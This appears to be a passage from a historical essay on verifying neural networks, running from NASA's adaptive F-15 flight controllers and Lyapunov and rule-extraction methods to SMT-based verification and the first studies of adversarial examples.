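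The test data must differ from the training data, but some test values in the guide's sample data are just averages of training values. At one speed and angle of attack, the training set has values of 0.000371 and 0.00093 at sideslip angles of 2 and 5 degrees, and the test set has their average, 0.00065, at 3.5 degrees. The neighbouring test values follow the same pattern. Testing on these values can show whether the network agrees with straight-line interpolation in the table, but it can't provide any new information about the aircraft.

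Each output must also stay within a stated range. Engineers can enforce this by clipping, which replaces any output beyond a limit with that limit. Clipping keeps the output in range for every input, but the clipped value may still be badly wrong.

Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote the guide's mathematical appendix, which covers sensitivity in more detail. He defined it as the rate at which each output changes with each input. As an example, he trained a network with eight hidden units on a surface with two smooth areas and a steep step between them, like one that might appear when an aircraft passes the speed of sound. The sensitivity was low in the smooth areas and high at the step, so he advised analysing the step most closely.

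Schumann also suggested that where sensitivity is low, a single correct test result could be evidence that the network is correct at nearby inputs too, provided its output has no abrupt changes. This comes close to Zakrzewski's argument, except that Schumann assumed the smoothness that a Lipschitz constant would have established. The small network with the spike at 1.3 shows why that assumption is risky. Its slope at $x$ = 2 is zero, so measuring sensitivity there would not reveal the spike.

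A training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step, and its stopping criterion can also be misleading, because the algorithm may stop when it has only stalled and not found a minimum of the error. Schumann showed how three algorithms behaved on the same smooth function of two variables. One reached the minimum, one stalled far from it, and one diverged.

A fixed error threshold is unreliable when the correct outputs are small. In one of Schumann's trials, the software reported success after only 100 steps because the error had fallen below its default threshold of 0.001. On the guide's sample data, a network that returned zero for all fifteen training examples would have a total squared error of about 0.0002, so it would pass without having learned anything.

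These checks were surprisingly modest, given that the static part of the IFCS was a good candidate for proof. Each derivative had its own small network with three to five inputs and hyperbolic-tangent units, and the software moved any input outside preset limits to the nearest limit. These are almost exactly the conditions for Zakrzewski's grid method, except that the upper limit on angle of attack depended on speed and altitude, so a verifier would have had to split the input region into several rectangles. None of the networks had more inputs than Zakrzewski's five-dimensional tank example, which a computer could check in a fraction of a second.

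The sample requirements allowed a maximum error of 15% of each derivative's range. The grid method might have proved that the network met this limit, depending on its weights, but a large Lipschitz constant would have made the bounds too loose. Mackall and colleagues checked the limit only at test points and did not cite Zakrzewski, although his patent application had been public for a year. The two groups seem to have had little influence on each other, though both worked on static networks for aircraft.

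### Why learning is harder to check

Mackall and colleagues left the special problems of online learning to research then under way at NASA. Jacklin and colleagues described several of these problems. Learning software behaves the same way each time if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, so it is not inherently random. But a pilot may switch the controller on, or its computer may restart, at any point in a flight. From a different starting state, the weights may settle on different values, some of which are better than nearby values but not the best overall.

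The controller must also learn something useful within a few seconds, and learning can fail because the controller is working well. When the aircraft flies smoothly, the commands hardly change, so the learning algorithm has little data except sensor noise. This can drive the estimated responses towards zero. To prevent that, engineers can pause the learning or deliberately keep the controls moving, but Jacklin and colleagues considered such fixes very difficult to verify.

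They added that learning is sometimes unnecessary. If engineers can predict the flight conditions, they can calculate suitable gains for each one in advance and have the computer switch between them. This avoids many of the problems of learning, but it may work poorly in conditions nobody anticipated, such as damage to the aircraft.

### Error bars on the network's output

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann tried to measure how much a learning network's output could be trusted from moment to moment. Their tool uses a Bayesian method, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates which weights are plausible given the data so far. From these it derives a range of outputs that should contain the correct value with a probability of 95%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range extends about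 two standard deviations on either side of the network's output.

A model with a single weight, $y = wx$, shows how this works. Suppose the estimate of $w$ from the data is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $x$ = 1 the output is 2, and the band runs from about 1.8 to 2.2. At $x$ = 5 the output is 10, and the band runs from about 9 to 11. The band is five times as wide because the uncertainty in $w$ is multiplied by $x$.

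Gupta and Schumann ran the tool on a simulated F-15 under three conditions. In normal flight, the network made a small correction after a pilot command at 1.5 seconds, and the band widened briefly before narrowing again. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle each time. The network had to make much larger corrections, and the bands were much wider. In the worse case, the output swung widely back and forth, and the aircraft was already very close to its limit of stability.

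Gupta, Guenther and colleagues got a similar result with a failed canard. The band was narrow before the failure and widened sharply after it. When the pilot moved the stick again later, the network still adapted, but the band was much narrower. They took this as a sign that the network was learning to handle the damage.

The band is useful as a warning, but it guarantees little. Even if all the assumptions hold, the correct value will lie outside the band 5% of the time, a rate far above Zakrzewski's limit of one failure in a billion. The assumptions may also be wrong. In the one-weight example, suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ and all the data came from near $x = 2$. The best weight is still about 2, but the correct value at $x = 5$ is 25, far above the band. A narrow band therefore means that the data leave little doubt about the weights, which is reassuring only if the model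 is suitable and the aircraft has not changed since the data were collected.

The usual account of the field's origin rests partly on the 2003 work by Schumann and colleagues. Gupta and Schumann cite what appears to be the same work when they argue that engineers must supplement verification with monitoring tools, because machine learning theory gives too little rigorous help. The aviation research behind the account therefore had mixed aims. Zakrzewski wanted bounds for every input, while Schumann and his colleagues also wanted to monitor a network whose behaviour they could not bound in advance.

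### Lyapunov functions

Some researchers tried to prove properties of the learning process itself. Their main tool was the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number falls at every step, the system approaches the state where the number is lowest.

Mackall and colleagues reported that the IFCS project planned to use a proof of this kind and listed the conditions for a verifier to check. The function must have continuous first derivatives, be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and grow without limit as distance from the equilibrium increases. It must also decrease at every step until the system reaches the equilibrium.

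The learning of a single weight is enough to show the method. Let $e_k$ be the difference between the weight and its correct value after $k$ steps, and suppose that each step removes a fraction $\eta$ of the error, so that $e_{k+1} = (1-\eta)e_k$. Take $V_k = e_k^2$ as the Lyapunov function. Then

$$V_{k+1} - V_k = \left[(1-\eta)^2 - 1\right] e_k^2.$$

This is negative for every nonzero error if $\eta$ lies between 0 and 2. With $\eta$ = 0.5, the error halves at each step. With $\eta$ = 2.5, the learning overcorrects, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing. Simulations could test only some of the possible starting errors, but this calculation covers all of them.

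Learning can be stable but too slow. With $\eta$ = 0.01 the proof still holds, but the error takes 69 steps to halve, or about seven seconds at ten steps a second. The correct weight also changes during flight, for example as damage gets worse. If it drifts by up to $d$ at each step and $\eta$ is at most 1, the proof guarantees only that the error eventually stays within about $d/\eta$. For $d$ = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 with the faster learning and 10 with the slower.

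The example also leaves out the aircraft. In a real controller, the weights affect the commands, which affect the aircraft's motion, which determines the next error. A proof for the whole system needs a Lyapunov function that includes the aircraft's state, and therefore a model of how the aircraft moves. Yerramalla and colleagues published a Lyapunov analysis of a network in an adaptive flight control system in 2003. But Jacklin and colleagues concluded that, in general, no formal method could guarantee learning within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the system's dynamics. Those assumptions are hardest to justify after sudden damage, when the controller most needs to learn.

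### Rules from the dynamic cell structure

Engineers could also analyze the first-generation learning network by rule extraction, which means freezing the network and rewriting it as a set of if-then rules. This is possible because the network's nodes resemble the entries in a table.

For example, a network might have one input, angle of attack, and nodes at 0, 4 and 10 degrees that give corrections of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. The boundaries between the nodes lie halfway, at 2 and 7 degrees. The network is therefore equivalent to three rules: below 2 degrees the correction is 0.001, between 2 and 7 degrees it is 0.002, and above 7 degrees it is 0.005. A reviewer can see at once that no correction exceeds 0.005, and an aeronautical engineer can judge whether each rule makes physical sense.

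With more inputs, the regions become irregular shapes with many flat faces, so exact rules for them are hard to read. A simpler rule, such as one that gives a separate range for each input, describes a rectangular box and may be wrong near the edges of the region. A property that a reviewer establishes from simplified rules therefore might not hold for the network itself.

The larger problem is that further learning makes the rules out of date. If learning moves the middle node from 4 to 5 degrees, the boundaries move to 2.5 and 7.5, and the old rules are wrong for inputs between the old and new boundaries. After a flight, extracted rules can help an engineer examine what a network has learned, but they can't guarantee what it will do after its next update. The technique also relies on the regions around the nodes, which the second-generation sigma-pi networks did not have.

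### Flights with the learning network disconnected

The static network and its controller first flew in 1999, and the aircraft's pitch handling was worse than it should have been. According to Williams-Hayes, the engineers realized only after the flights that they had trained the network on data for the aircraft with square engine nozzles, when its current nozzles were round. This mistake was in the network's table, so a proof that the network matched the table would not have found it.

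When NASA revived the project in 2001, the team deliberately left the faulty network in place, which gave the learning system a real error to find. During flights in the summer of 2003, the online-learning network calculated corrections, which the aircraft recorded and transmitted to the ground. The controller did not use them, so a bad correction could not endanger the pilot.

In one test, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the computer moved the control surfaces at different frequencies for 15 seconds. The learning required the controls to keep moving, and the different frequencies allowed the identification algorithm to separate the effects of the surfaces. The algorithm tested each estimate, and the learning network used only those that passed. The first valid estimate of the main stabilator derivative arrived after about four seconds, and the network then began to correct the stored value.

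The average corrections that the algorithm identified in two such manoeuvres were:

| Derivative | First manoeuvre | Second manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment, by angle of attack | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment, by stabilator position | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Vertical force, by angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force, by stabilator position | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The two pitching-moment corrections were consistent between manoeuvres, and the first changed the stored value by more than 50%. The vertical-force corrections varied much more but were small compared with the stored values. The algorithm estimated only 13 of the 26 derivatives, because pilot inputs tended to move some surfaces together, which made their effects hard to tell apart. For the other 13, the controller would have had to rely on the static network despite its errors.

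Williams-Hayes then entered the corrections from the first manoeuvre into a simulator. The predicted handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best level in the military standard. A separate method predicted an improvement of more than two points on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate an aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). She concluded that pitch handling would have been better if the controller had used the corrections in flight.

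That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and comes from one flight condition. The simulator used fixed averages from the identification algorithm, whereas in flight the controller would have received continually changing corrections from the learning network. The simulation therefore supports the identification algorithm more than it supports the network.

### Flights with the learning networks engaged

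In the 2006 flights, the networks' corrections did affect the control surfaces. The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, and the engineers treated the software as experimental. The engineers limited the size of the weights and made the networks ignore small errors so that the networks would not adapt constantly.

Bomben and colleagues also describe a safety monitor called a floating limiter. The system disengaged immediately if a network's command crossed fixed outer limits. A narrower window within those limits shifted slowly to follow the command. The command could change freely inside the window, but if it pushed against the edge, the limiter restricted how fast it could move. If the command stayed at the edge too long, the system disengaged. The limiter therefore let a network make a large, gradual correction for a jammed surface but blocked sudden, extreme commands.

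The limiter guaranteed that the commands it passed on stayed within set limits on size and speed, whatever the networks had learned. This is a stronger kind of assurance than the error bars offer, but it covers only size and speed. A network could still make the aircraft harder to fly while staying within every limit.

The engineers simulated two kinds of failure, either freezing the left stabilator at up to 4 degrees from its normal position or changing how strongly the canards responded to the angle of attack. The aircraft needs this canard response for stability, and the most severe setting made the canards respond in the opposite direction at half the normal strength. Because the interface allowed about 450 configurations, the team tested only a small subset.

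Before the flights, engineers found that the frozen stabilator caused unwanted coupling between the axes, so that a command in one axis disturbed another, and the networks did not reduce this. The original controller calculated in advance how much yaw to combine with each roll, which contributed to the coupling. The engineers replaced the yaw part with a conventional design, after which the networks could handle the coupling better. Bomben and colleagues considered the change necessary for acceptable handling with a failure. The adaptive system's success thus depended partly on engineers who had seen the failure in advance and redesigned the controller to handle it.

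Unusual combinations of surface positions could also overload the structure. With the left stabilator frozen 4 degrees from its normal position, the right one moved 3 degrees and each aileron more than 5.5 degrees to compensate. The team wanted to monitor the loads on board, but their model needed too much memory for the flight computer. Instead, they permitted only manoeuvres for which the model predicted loads of at most 70% of the design limit, and engineers on the ground watched the loads during each flight. The team also abandoned supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources.

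Earlier simulations had predicted mixed benefits. Gupta and colleagues compared how the aircraft responded to canard failures with the network on and off. The network noticeably reduced the initial disturbance when the failure reversed the canards, but had almost no effect when the failure made their response too strong. It also made no visible difference to how the aircraft responded to the pilot afterwards. The simple equations engineers normally use to predict handling fitted less well for a damaged aircraft with a fully trained network, so their predictions were less reliable in the cases NASA had built the system for.

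The project aimed to improve handling by one level under a simulated failure. Pilots rated the handling as they flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with the networks on and off. The results with a frozen stabilator were again mixed. John Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response but came with a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. A stability proof for the controller and the aircraft alone could miss this problem, because the pilot is also part of the loop.

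### Certification a decade later

The F-15 was a research aircraft with a test pilot, a control room and a conventional controller to fall back on. A civil aircraft would need approval without most of these protections. Jacklin and colleagues had pointed out that DO-178B contained no explicit guidance for adaptive systems, and that certified software must behave in service as it did during testing. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a learning controller, which is useful because its behaviour changes.

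The FAA published the study by Wilkinson and colleagues in 2016, ten years after the F-15 flights. The aircraft's safeguards do not remove the obstacles that the study describes. Even with limits on the weights, there are far too many combinations of values to test. Ten weights with only 100 possible values each would have $10^{20}$ combinations, and real weights can take far more values.

The F-15 team also didn't have to define the correct output of a network that had kept learning, because they asked pilots to rate the whole aircraft. The pilots' ratings can show that a particular adaptation helped with a particular failure, but not what the network should output on a flight with a different history.

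Lyapunov functions most directly address the remaining obstacle, which is the stability of the learning and of the aircraft, but each proof applies only to the aircraft model it uses. An engineer can include a jammed stabilator in that model, as the F-15 team did in their simulations, but must also decide which other kinds of damage to include and how to justify leaving out the rest.

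## Interval methods and logic solvers outside aviation, 1993–2012

Besides certification, researchers had another reason to prove things about networks. In the early 1990s, some wanted to extract readable if-then rules from trained networks. Most turned each unit into its own rule, which works only if single units stand for something recognizable. Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) proposed checking each rule against the whole network. Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, had already described the method in a 1993 technical report, six years before Zakrzewski's patent application.

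### Validity intervals

Thrun's rules have the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is $C$". The network assigns class $C$ whenever its output exceeds a threshold. To check a rule, Thrun assumed that some input in the box gives an output below the threshold and looked for a contradiction.

His method, validity interval analysis, assigns every unit a range in which its activation must lie. The logistic function always rises, so a range for a unit's activation corresponds to exactly one range for its weighted sum. This turns the limits on one layer into linear constraints on the layer before it. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, can then tighten the ranges one at a time. The forward phase uses the ranges in one layer to narrow those in the next, and the backward phase uses them to narrow those in the layer before.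 If a range becomes empty, no input fits the assumption and the rule is proved.

The backward phase matters because a single forward pass can fail to prove a true claim. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, that both compute the logistic function of $x$. The output, $a - b$, is always zero, and the claim to prove is that it stays below 0.1. Each unit ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, so a forward pass shows only that the output is at most 0.46.

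Suppose the output is at least 0.1. Then $a$ must be at least 0.37 and $b$ at most 0.63. Inverting the logistic function shows that $x$ must lie between −0.54 and 0.54, which keeps both units between 0.37 and 0.63. Another round narrows the range of both units to between 0.47 and 0.53. In the third round $a$ would have to be at least 0.57, which is outside its range, so the assumption is false and the claim holds.

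The method is sound but not complete. If the network has another identical pair of units, $c$ and $d$, and its output is $a - b + c - d$, the output is still always zero, but the intervals no longer shrink, because for any value of $a$ the method has to allow for $c - d$ making up the difference. Thrun attributed this weakness to linear programming handling each layer of weights separately, and he warned that it could cause the method to miss correct rules.

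To refute a rule, one can find an input that breaks it or prove the opposite rule, that no input in the box belongs to $C$. If the box contains both classes, neither rule is true. Thrun suggested splitting such a box and trying again on the parts.

### A robot arm above a table

Thrun tested the method on a network that predicted where the tip of a robot arm would be, given the angles of its joints. The arm, a Mitsubishi RV-M1 with five joints, stood on a table that it could hit. A configuration was safe if the tip stayed above the table. He trained the network on 8,192 examples and gave it five hidden units and four outputs, three for the position of the tip and one for its angle to the table. (He also gives it four inputs, which is odd, since his rules refer to five joint angles.)

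He started each rule as a single random configuration and enlarged it in small steps for as long as the analysis could confirm it. One rule started from the joint angles 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees. It had an upper and a lower limit for each joint, but eight of these ten limits turned out to be unnecessary. The simplified rule was that the arm is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. That rule alone covered 17.1% of all configurations.

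Later rules started from configurations that no earlier rule covered, and they grew steadily smaller:

| Rules extracted | Average share covered by one rule | Share covered by all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun claims in the text that 11 rules cover more than half the space on average, which doesn't fit his table. The boundary between safe and unsafe configurations is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space on both sides of it. Many of the rules needed near the boundary are too specific to be very informative. Thrun wrote that networks "are their own best description" and doubted that compact rules would exist for every network.

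The rules are proven only for the network, so if it estimates the tip to be a few centimetres too high, the real arm can hit the table in a configuration that the analysis confirmed as safe. Thrun called the network considerably accurate but, unlike Zakrzewski, gave no bound on its error.

Others developed the idea to explain networks, for example to doctors who need a reason for a diagnosis. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003), in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, cited Thrun but carried ranges through the network only forwards, and used gradient descent to grow a point into a box. For one network, 64 rules covered every sampled input. On another data set, the networks needed more than 47,000 rules on average to cover about 81% of the samples, too many to serve as an explanation. The algorithm also scanned the input space with evenly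 spaced points, so its running time grew exponentially with the number of inputs, and none of the four data sets had more than six inputs.

### Networks as communicating automata

In 2005, three researchers at the University of Kent tried to verify the learning process itself, with neural controllers in mind. They objected that the 2003 work by Schumann and colleagues only monitored learning in operation and could not guarantee stability at the design stage.

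The researchers modelled each unit as an automaton, a machine that moves between a few locations according to fixed rules. The automata passed activations to one another through channels. The network had two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and its task was to learn XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every state the system can reach. They added a test automaton that would enter a failure state if the network had not learned XOR within 5,000 units of model time or gave a wrong answer after that. The model checker showed that the failure state was unreachable.

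NASA's engineers would have liked to prove this kind of deadline for learning. But this result applies to a task with four training patterns and to settings the researchers chose, including an arbitrary length for the unit of time. In a damaged aircraft, a network wouldn't have a short, known list of patterns to learn from. The Kent group presented the work only as a preliminary step.

### Boxes around a smooth curve

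In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, then at the University of Genoa, studied how to verify a network with fixed weights, using a general-purpose solver for most of the reasoning. They called a network safe if its output stays between two limits for every input in a given box. Their examples of such limits were the reach of an industrial robot, the share of a component in a mixture and the dose of a drug.

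They used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a formula that combines true-or-false choices with arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. Here the formula describes the network and requires its output to be outside the limits, so the network is safe if the formula has no solution.

The difficulty is the logistic function $\sigma$, which contains an exponential. No algorithm can decide every formula in the theories that include such functions. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the curve with a row of boxes that enclose it, each of width $p$. The curve is nowhere steeper than 1/4, so

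$$0 \le \sigma(x + p) - \sigma(x) \le \frac{p}{4},$$

and a box of height $p/4$ is always tall enough. With $p$ = 0.5, for instance, one box covers weighted sums from 0.5 to 1. The curve runs from 0.622 to 0.731 there, and the box extends from 0.622 to 0.747. The boxes and the linear formulas between the layers form an abstraction, a simplified network whose possible outputs include all those of the real one. If the abstraction is safe, the network is too.

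The reverse does not hold, because the solver may find a bad output that only the extra space in the boxes allows. For example, a single logistic unit with inputs from 0 to 0.7 has a maximum output of 0.668, but the box allows outputs up to 0.747. If the claim is that the output never exceeds 0.7, the solver returns a counterexample, the range of inputs from 0.5 to 0.7. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, would run the real network on the midpoint, 0.6, and get 0.646. This is below 0.7, so the counterexample is spurious, and the tool refines the abstraction by narrowing the boxes. With $p$ = 0.25, the highest value that any box allows is 0.685, which proves the claim.

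NeVer repeats this loop until the solver proves safety or the real network breaks the limits at a midpoint. After each spurious counterexample, it refines the abstraction by dividing $p$ by a fixed number everywhere. This is simpler than the established technique in program verification, which uses the counterexample to decide where the abstraction needs more detail.

### Six joints and three hidden units

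Pulina and Tacchella also chose a robot arm, the six-joint PUMA 500. Their network predicted the position of the arm's end along one axis. It had six inputs, three hidden units and one output, with 25 weights and biases in total. They trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and wanted to know whether its predictions would stay in that range.

By ordinary standards the network was good. When they left out each example in turn and retrained, the typical error was 2.4 centimetres and the largest was 12.3. They started the verification with $p$ = 0.5, divided it by 1.1 after each spurious counterexample, and used the solver HySAT:

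| Limits (metres) | Result | Rounds | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | Unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | Unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | Unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | Safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | Safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | Safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The tightest limits they could prove were 64% wider than the ones they wanted. This was mostly because of the network rather than the method, since the network's output did exceed 0.55 metres for some input. At another input, chosen by the solver, the simulator put the arm at 0.17 metres, while the network predicted 0.484. That error of 31 centimetres is two and a half times the largest one in their cross-validation, which is good evidence that the solver was finding faults that ordinary testing had missed.

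They used these inputs to repair the network. Adding one of them to the training data, with the simulator's answer as the label, let them prove limits of ±0.4. For ten networks that each got one random input instead, the provable limits ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6. A second round of repair tightened the limits to ±0.355. In most applications no simulator can supply the right answer, so they also tried an automatic version that used the network's own output as the label, which reached ±0.45. They had no theoretical explanation for the improvement, and they noted that retraining on an extra example can make a previously provable bound unprovable.

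The property is weak, because a network that always returned zero would pass every check in the table. *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post on a later verifier, called the range check a bit boring and doubted that the technique would scale beyond such a tiny network.

### The cost of precision

That doubt was justified. Pulina and Tacchella measured what narrower boxes cost by proving the same easy limits, ±0.65, for the same network three times:

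| Box width $p$ | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

About ten boxes cover the whole curve when $p$ = 0.5, but nearly 2,700 are needed when $p$ = 0.005. Each of the three hidden units can be in any of these boxes, giving some 19 billion combinations. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but not enough to keep the running time short. The tool therefore starts with wide boxes and narrows them only when necessary.

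To test whether better solvers would help, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) extensively compared the best ones available in *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*. In a conference version the year before, they had concluded that the formulas were hard for all current solvers and that this limited what anyone could verify in practice. Later researchers cite the 2012 comparison for a limit of about 20 hidden units when a solver receives the whole network as a single formula.

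Smooth activation functions caused much of the trouble. The logistic curve has no straight piece, so every set of boxes leaves some space around it that may produce another spurious counterexample, whereas a ReLU has two straight pieces and can be described exactly with two cases. Boxes may also not have been the best choice. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to represent the logistic function in iSAT, the successor to HySAT. Boxes of width 0.5 were clearly slower than writing out the exponential formula, which iSAT can process directly. A purpose-built routine that carries ranges through the curve and back through its inverse was at least as fast as the formula on every test. Thrun had carried ranges through the logistic function in the same way in the 1990s.

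### Claims to be first

Pulina and Tacchella wrote in 2010 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had investigated the formal verification of this kind of machine learning. They cite neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski. A later survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, classed Zakrzewski's work separately, as analytical, and named the 2010 paper as the first on automated verification. Pulina and Tacchella are two of the survey's four authors, so this judgement is not independent.

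The claim holds for SMT solvers but is hard to defend for automated proof in general, because Thrun's program had confirmed properties over whole boxes of inputs some fifteen years earlier. His work is also evidence against the view that rigorous analysis of networks began in aviation, although he wanted to explain networks rather than certify them.

The 2010 paper cites the 2003 work by Schumann and colleagues as an example of statistical methods that sample inputs and can offer only a probabilistic guarantee. Pulina and Tacchella therefore knew of NASA's research, as the Kent group did, but both groups used it to show what was missing and took their techniques from computer science.

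### What a researcher could prove in 2012

In 2012, a researcher could prove that the output of a static network with a handful of inputs and perhaps twenty smooth units stayed within limits, or get an input that broke them. The researcher could also use Thrun's method to confirm that every input in a box belonged to one class. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper also dealt with global sensitivity, which is how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input, and local invariance, which is a limit on the output within a chosen region of the inputs. Researchers were already trying to prove local properties before the paper on adversarial examples appeared in December 2013.

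These methods could not verify networks with hundreds of units or give any general guarantee about learning. There was also a shortage of specifications, which faster solvers would not have fixed. Pulina and Tacchella pointed out that networks are most useful where nobody knows the function they are supposed to compute. The owner of a robot arm at least knew how far it could reach, but nobody could write down which of the possible images a network for reading handwritten digits should recognize as a 3.

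## Adversarial examples and the new property to prove, 2013–2016

Nobody could specify exactly what makes an image a handwritten 3, but researchers expected that a change too small for a person to notice would not alter a good image classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013) that this expectation was false for every network they had tried. They could make a network mislabel an image by altering it slightly in a carefully chosen way, and they called the altered images adversarial examples.

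### Searching for the smallest change

Let $x$ be an image whose $m$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1, $f$ the classifier and $l$ some wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces this label:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. The problem is hard to solve directly because the label jumps from one value to another. The researchers therefore minimized

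$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r, l),$$

where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label $l$. Training uses the same kind of loss, but it holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. The search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The constant $c$ sets the price of changing it, and the researchers varied $c$ to find a change that was small but still produced the wrong label.

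For a network, this procedure finds a small change that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. Finding such a change therefore proves that the network is unstable near $x$, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is stable there.

Six of the classifiers recognized MNIST digits. Three were linear, two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, and one was built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The researchers also attacked AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube images.

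They reported that the search succeeded on every sample. For AlexNet, the average distortion (the root mean square change per pixel) was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing the classification of the digits took more distortion, from 0.058 to 0.14. More accurate models were not always more stable. A network with a test error of 1.54% was fooled by an average distortion of only 0.065, while a linear classifier that got 20% of the test digits wrong required 0.14.

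Random noise reduced accuracy far less. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. An engineer who tested a network with random noise could easily have concluded that it was robust.

The same altered image often worked on more than one network. To measure this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. They then altered the test images to defeat one network and showed them to the others. They also repeated the test with the distortion enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1. The error rates were:

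| Network shown the images | Original distortion | Enlarged distortion | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network under attack | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

Szegedy and colleagues described the share of adversarial examples that transferred as relatively large. That is generous for the 5.9%, since the third network already misclassified 2.1% of the unaltered test images. The enlarged distortions are much stronger evidence of transfer, because random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Networks trained on separate sets of images evidently shared some weaknesses.

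The researchers also added adversarial examples to the training data, much as Pulina and Tacchella had done with inputs from their solver. This cut the test error of a small network from about 1.6% to below 1.2%, but only when they generated examples for the outputs of each layer.

### What a large Lipschitz bound means

Szegedy and colleagues then calculated how much AlexNet could magnify a small change. Like Zakrzewski, they multiplied the norms of the weight matrices. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of a network with $K$ layers and weight matrices $W_k$, then

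$$\|\phi(x + r) - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|, \qquad L = \prod_{k=1}^{K} L_k, \qquad L_k \le \|W_k\|.$$

The ReLUs do not increase the product because they never move two values further apart. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product, excluding the layers that normalize contrast, is about 793,000.

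This value of $L$ is far too large to prove anything useful. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ times the length of the change to the input. If the correct category's score leads every other by 10, the label is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only for changes shorter than about 0.000009. Altering a single pixel value by one step out of 255 is a change of about 0.004.

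But the large bound doesn't prove that AlexNet is fragile either. Consider a network with two positive inputs and two layers. The first layer multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers cancel, so the output equals the input and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the norms allows for the worst case, in which every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most, and a real network may contain no such direction.

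Even the exact Lipschitz constant would describe only the network's steepest slope over all inputs, which might occur at inputs that look nothing like photographs. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a small bound on the constant guarantees that no adversarial examples exist, but a large bound does not imply that they do. Their evidence that networks were fragile came from the altered images.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) includes a proof that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Its automatically computed upper bound for AlexNet was 36 million, "probably well above" the true value. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives an estimate from below of 0.0073, the steepest slope between pairs drawn from 500 sample images. If the network was scaled the same way in both papers,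 the true constant could lie anywhere in a range of nearly ten orders of magnitude. The lower figure is also a poor guide to adversarial examples, because unrelated photographs are far apart and the average slope between them can hide a steep step.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but dense among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't assume such a distribution and applies even to a linear classifier.

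Suppose a score is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input gives

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta.$$

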